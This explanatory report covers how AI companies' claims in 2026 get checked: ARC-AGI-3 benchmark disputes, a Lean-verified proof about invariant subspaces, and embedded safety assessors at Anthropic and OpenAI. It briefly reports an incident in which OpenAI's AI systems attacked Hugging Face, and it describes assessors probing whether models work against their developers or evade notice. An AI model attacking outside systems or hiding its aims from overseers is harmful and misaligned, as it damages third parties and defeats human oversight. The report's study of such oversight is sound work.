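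The two scores also give different impressions of progress. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a standard score of 62.7% and an adapted score of 99.9% for the model that OpenAI had released in September, so the standard score rose by 7.6 points between the two models and the adapted score by 0.1. A reader who saw only the adapted scores might think progress had stalled, when the model had reached the top of the scale.

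OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed earlier in the year about how models should be tested. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.6 Sol through its own software and announced that it had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, because the official software discarded its reasoning after every action, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every company kept the comparison fair. A referee reading OpenAI's claim would have had trouble spotting the difference in setup, since the score was presumably accurate for the software OpenAI used.

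ARC Prize's check has limits too. Its main results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% but leaves out the lower standard score, which readers have to find elsewhere. Five AI laboratories sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize has set up an academic panel to audit its testing.

### A proof that a computer can check

Anthropic's paper on the invariant subspace problem did not need a trusted tester. In finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps some line into itself, and mathematicians use such lines to break a transformation into simpler pieces. The problem is whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, that is, whether every bounded linear operator T on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed subspace M, other than {0} and the whole space, with T(M) ⊆ M.

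Claude proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Its five-page paper, which Anthropic published on GitHub on 2 December 2026, constructs an operator as the limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then shows by contradiction that it has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, after reading a construction from OpenAI's October work on a weaker version of the question.

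Human checking had a mixed record on the invariant subspace problem. In January 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes. Other mathematicians found a gap within days, and the pair withdrew the paper. Two preprints from 2023 also claimed that the answer was yes. In 2024 a peer-reviewed journal, *Axioms*, published a supposed solution, and readers then found basic mistakes in it, according to the encyclopedia article *Invariant subspace problem*.

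Anthropic published its proof along with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from earlier ones, so readers don't have to trust the author or search for a missing step. People still have to check that the Lean theorem matches the paper's. Anthropic acknowledged that no machine had done this, and listed the differences it knew of, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate in the Lean version. The company had avoided this problem when it formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. It explained that Lean's main library already contained a statement of that theorem, and that a program had confirmed that Anthropic's statement matched it.

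Outsiders compared the statements within four days. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checkers. It also expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert space, not the more general Banach spaces, where mathematicians had known the answer since the 1980s. It then deliberately deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, which made the theorem false, and Lean rejected that version. The audit also implies that both preprints from 2023 are wrong, unless Lean or its library has a fault.

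### Claims that carry their own check

Some claims are far easier to check than to discover, and a company can publish those with everything a sceptic needs to verify them, but others depend on information that only the company has.

| Claim | Who can check it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical counterexample | Anyone with algebra software | The announcement |
| A long proof | Anyone with a proof checker | A formal version, and a person to read the statement |
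| A benchmark score | Whoever runs the benchmark | Access to the model, and hidden questions |
| How much AI speeds up a company's research | Assessors inside the company | Internal records and interviews |
| That a model will not cause serious harm | Nobody completely | More tests than anyone can run |

The Jacobian counterexample is in the first row because a computer can confirm that the map meets the conjecture's conditions but sends two different points to the same place, and so has no inverse. In the last row, a test that finds no harm always leaves untested situations in which harm might still occur.

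Also, confirming that a result is correct may not show how often the model fails. Anthropic disclosed that Claude's first 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis all failed and that the two sessions together produced 31 million tokens (fragments of text). If the announcement had given only the proof, readers could have verified it just as easily but would have learned much less about the model's ability.

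The ARC-AGI-3 score and the operator in Anthropic's proof are not dangerous in themselves, but the checks on them did not test for hazards. A model that quickly works out the rules of an unfamiliar game might also find its way around an unfamiliar computer network, and ARC Prize does not test for that. A proof checker would accept a correct attack on an encryption method just as it would accept a theorem about operators. When Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic methods that same week, they relied on their own judgement and their talks with the US government.

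### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside researchers assess their safety from the inside. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work with "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some was commercially sensitive. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

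METR published its first report under this arrangement three weeks later. Its staff did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

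METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions may therefore have reduced a risk as well as protected Anthropic's business, and readers cannot tell how much they did of each. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

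OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
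| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

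Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the whole programme fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

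### How assessors differ from referees

Embedded assessors can observe a model during development, whereas referees read a finished paper and most outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A rule about when to publish papers would not have caught it either, since the harm came from a model the company was still using internally.

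Assessors have less power than referees in other respects. A journal editor chooses the referees and can reject a paper on their advice, whereas companies choose their own assessors, and nothing in the published terms lets an assessor stop a release or training run. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted report. The public will see only the redacted report, whereas readers of a journal paper get the text that the referees approved.

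METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports are the closest parallel to refereeing, though few referees publish their disagreements with an author under their own name, as METR does. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on the danger of AI automating AI research in a February report. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

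Assessors also look for danger, unlike most referees. They examine how a company's models behave and how well the company monitors them, but nobody has asked them to judge whether a particular method is safe to publish. The company still makes that decision alone, as a university group does before posting to arXiv. If more companies accepted Nature's invitation to submit their models for review, referees could ask about the methods that system cards leave out. A company that keeps a method secret to stay ahead of its rivals has little reason to accept, because assessors will vouch for its safety work without requiring it to reveal the method.
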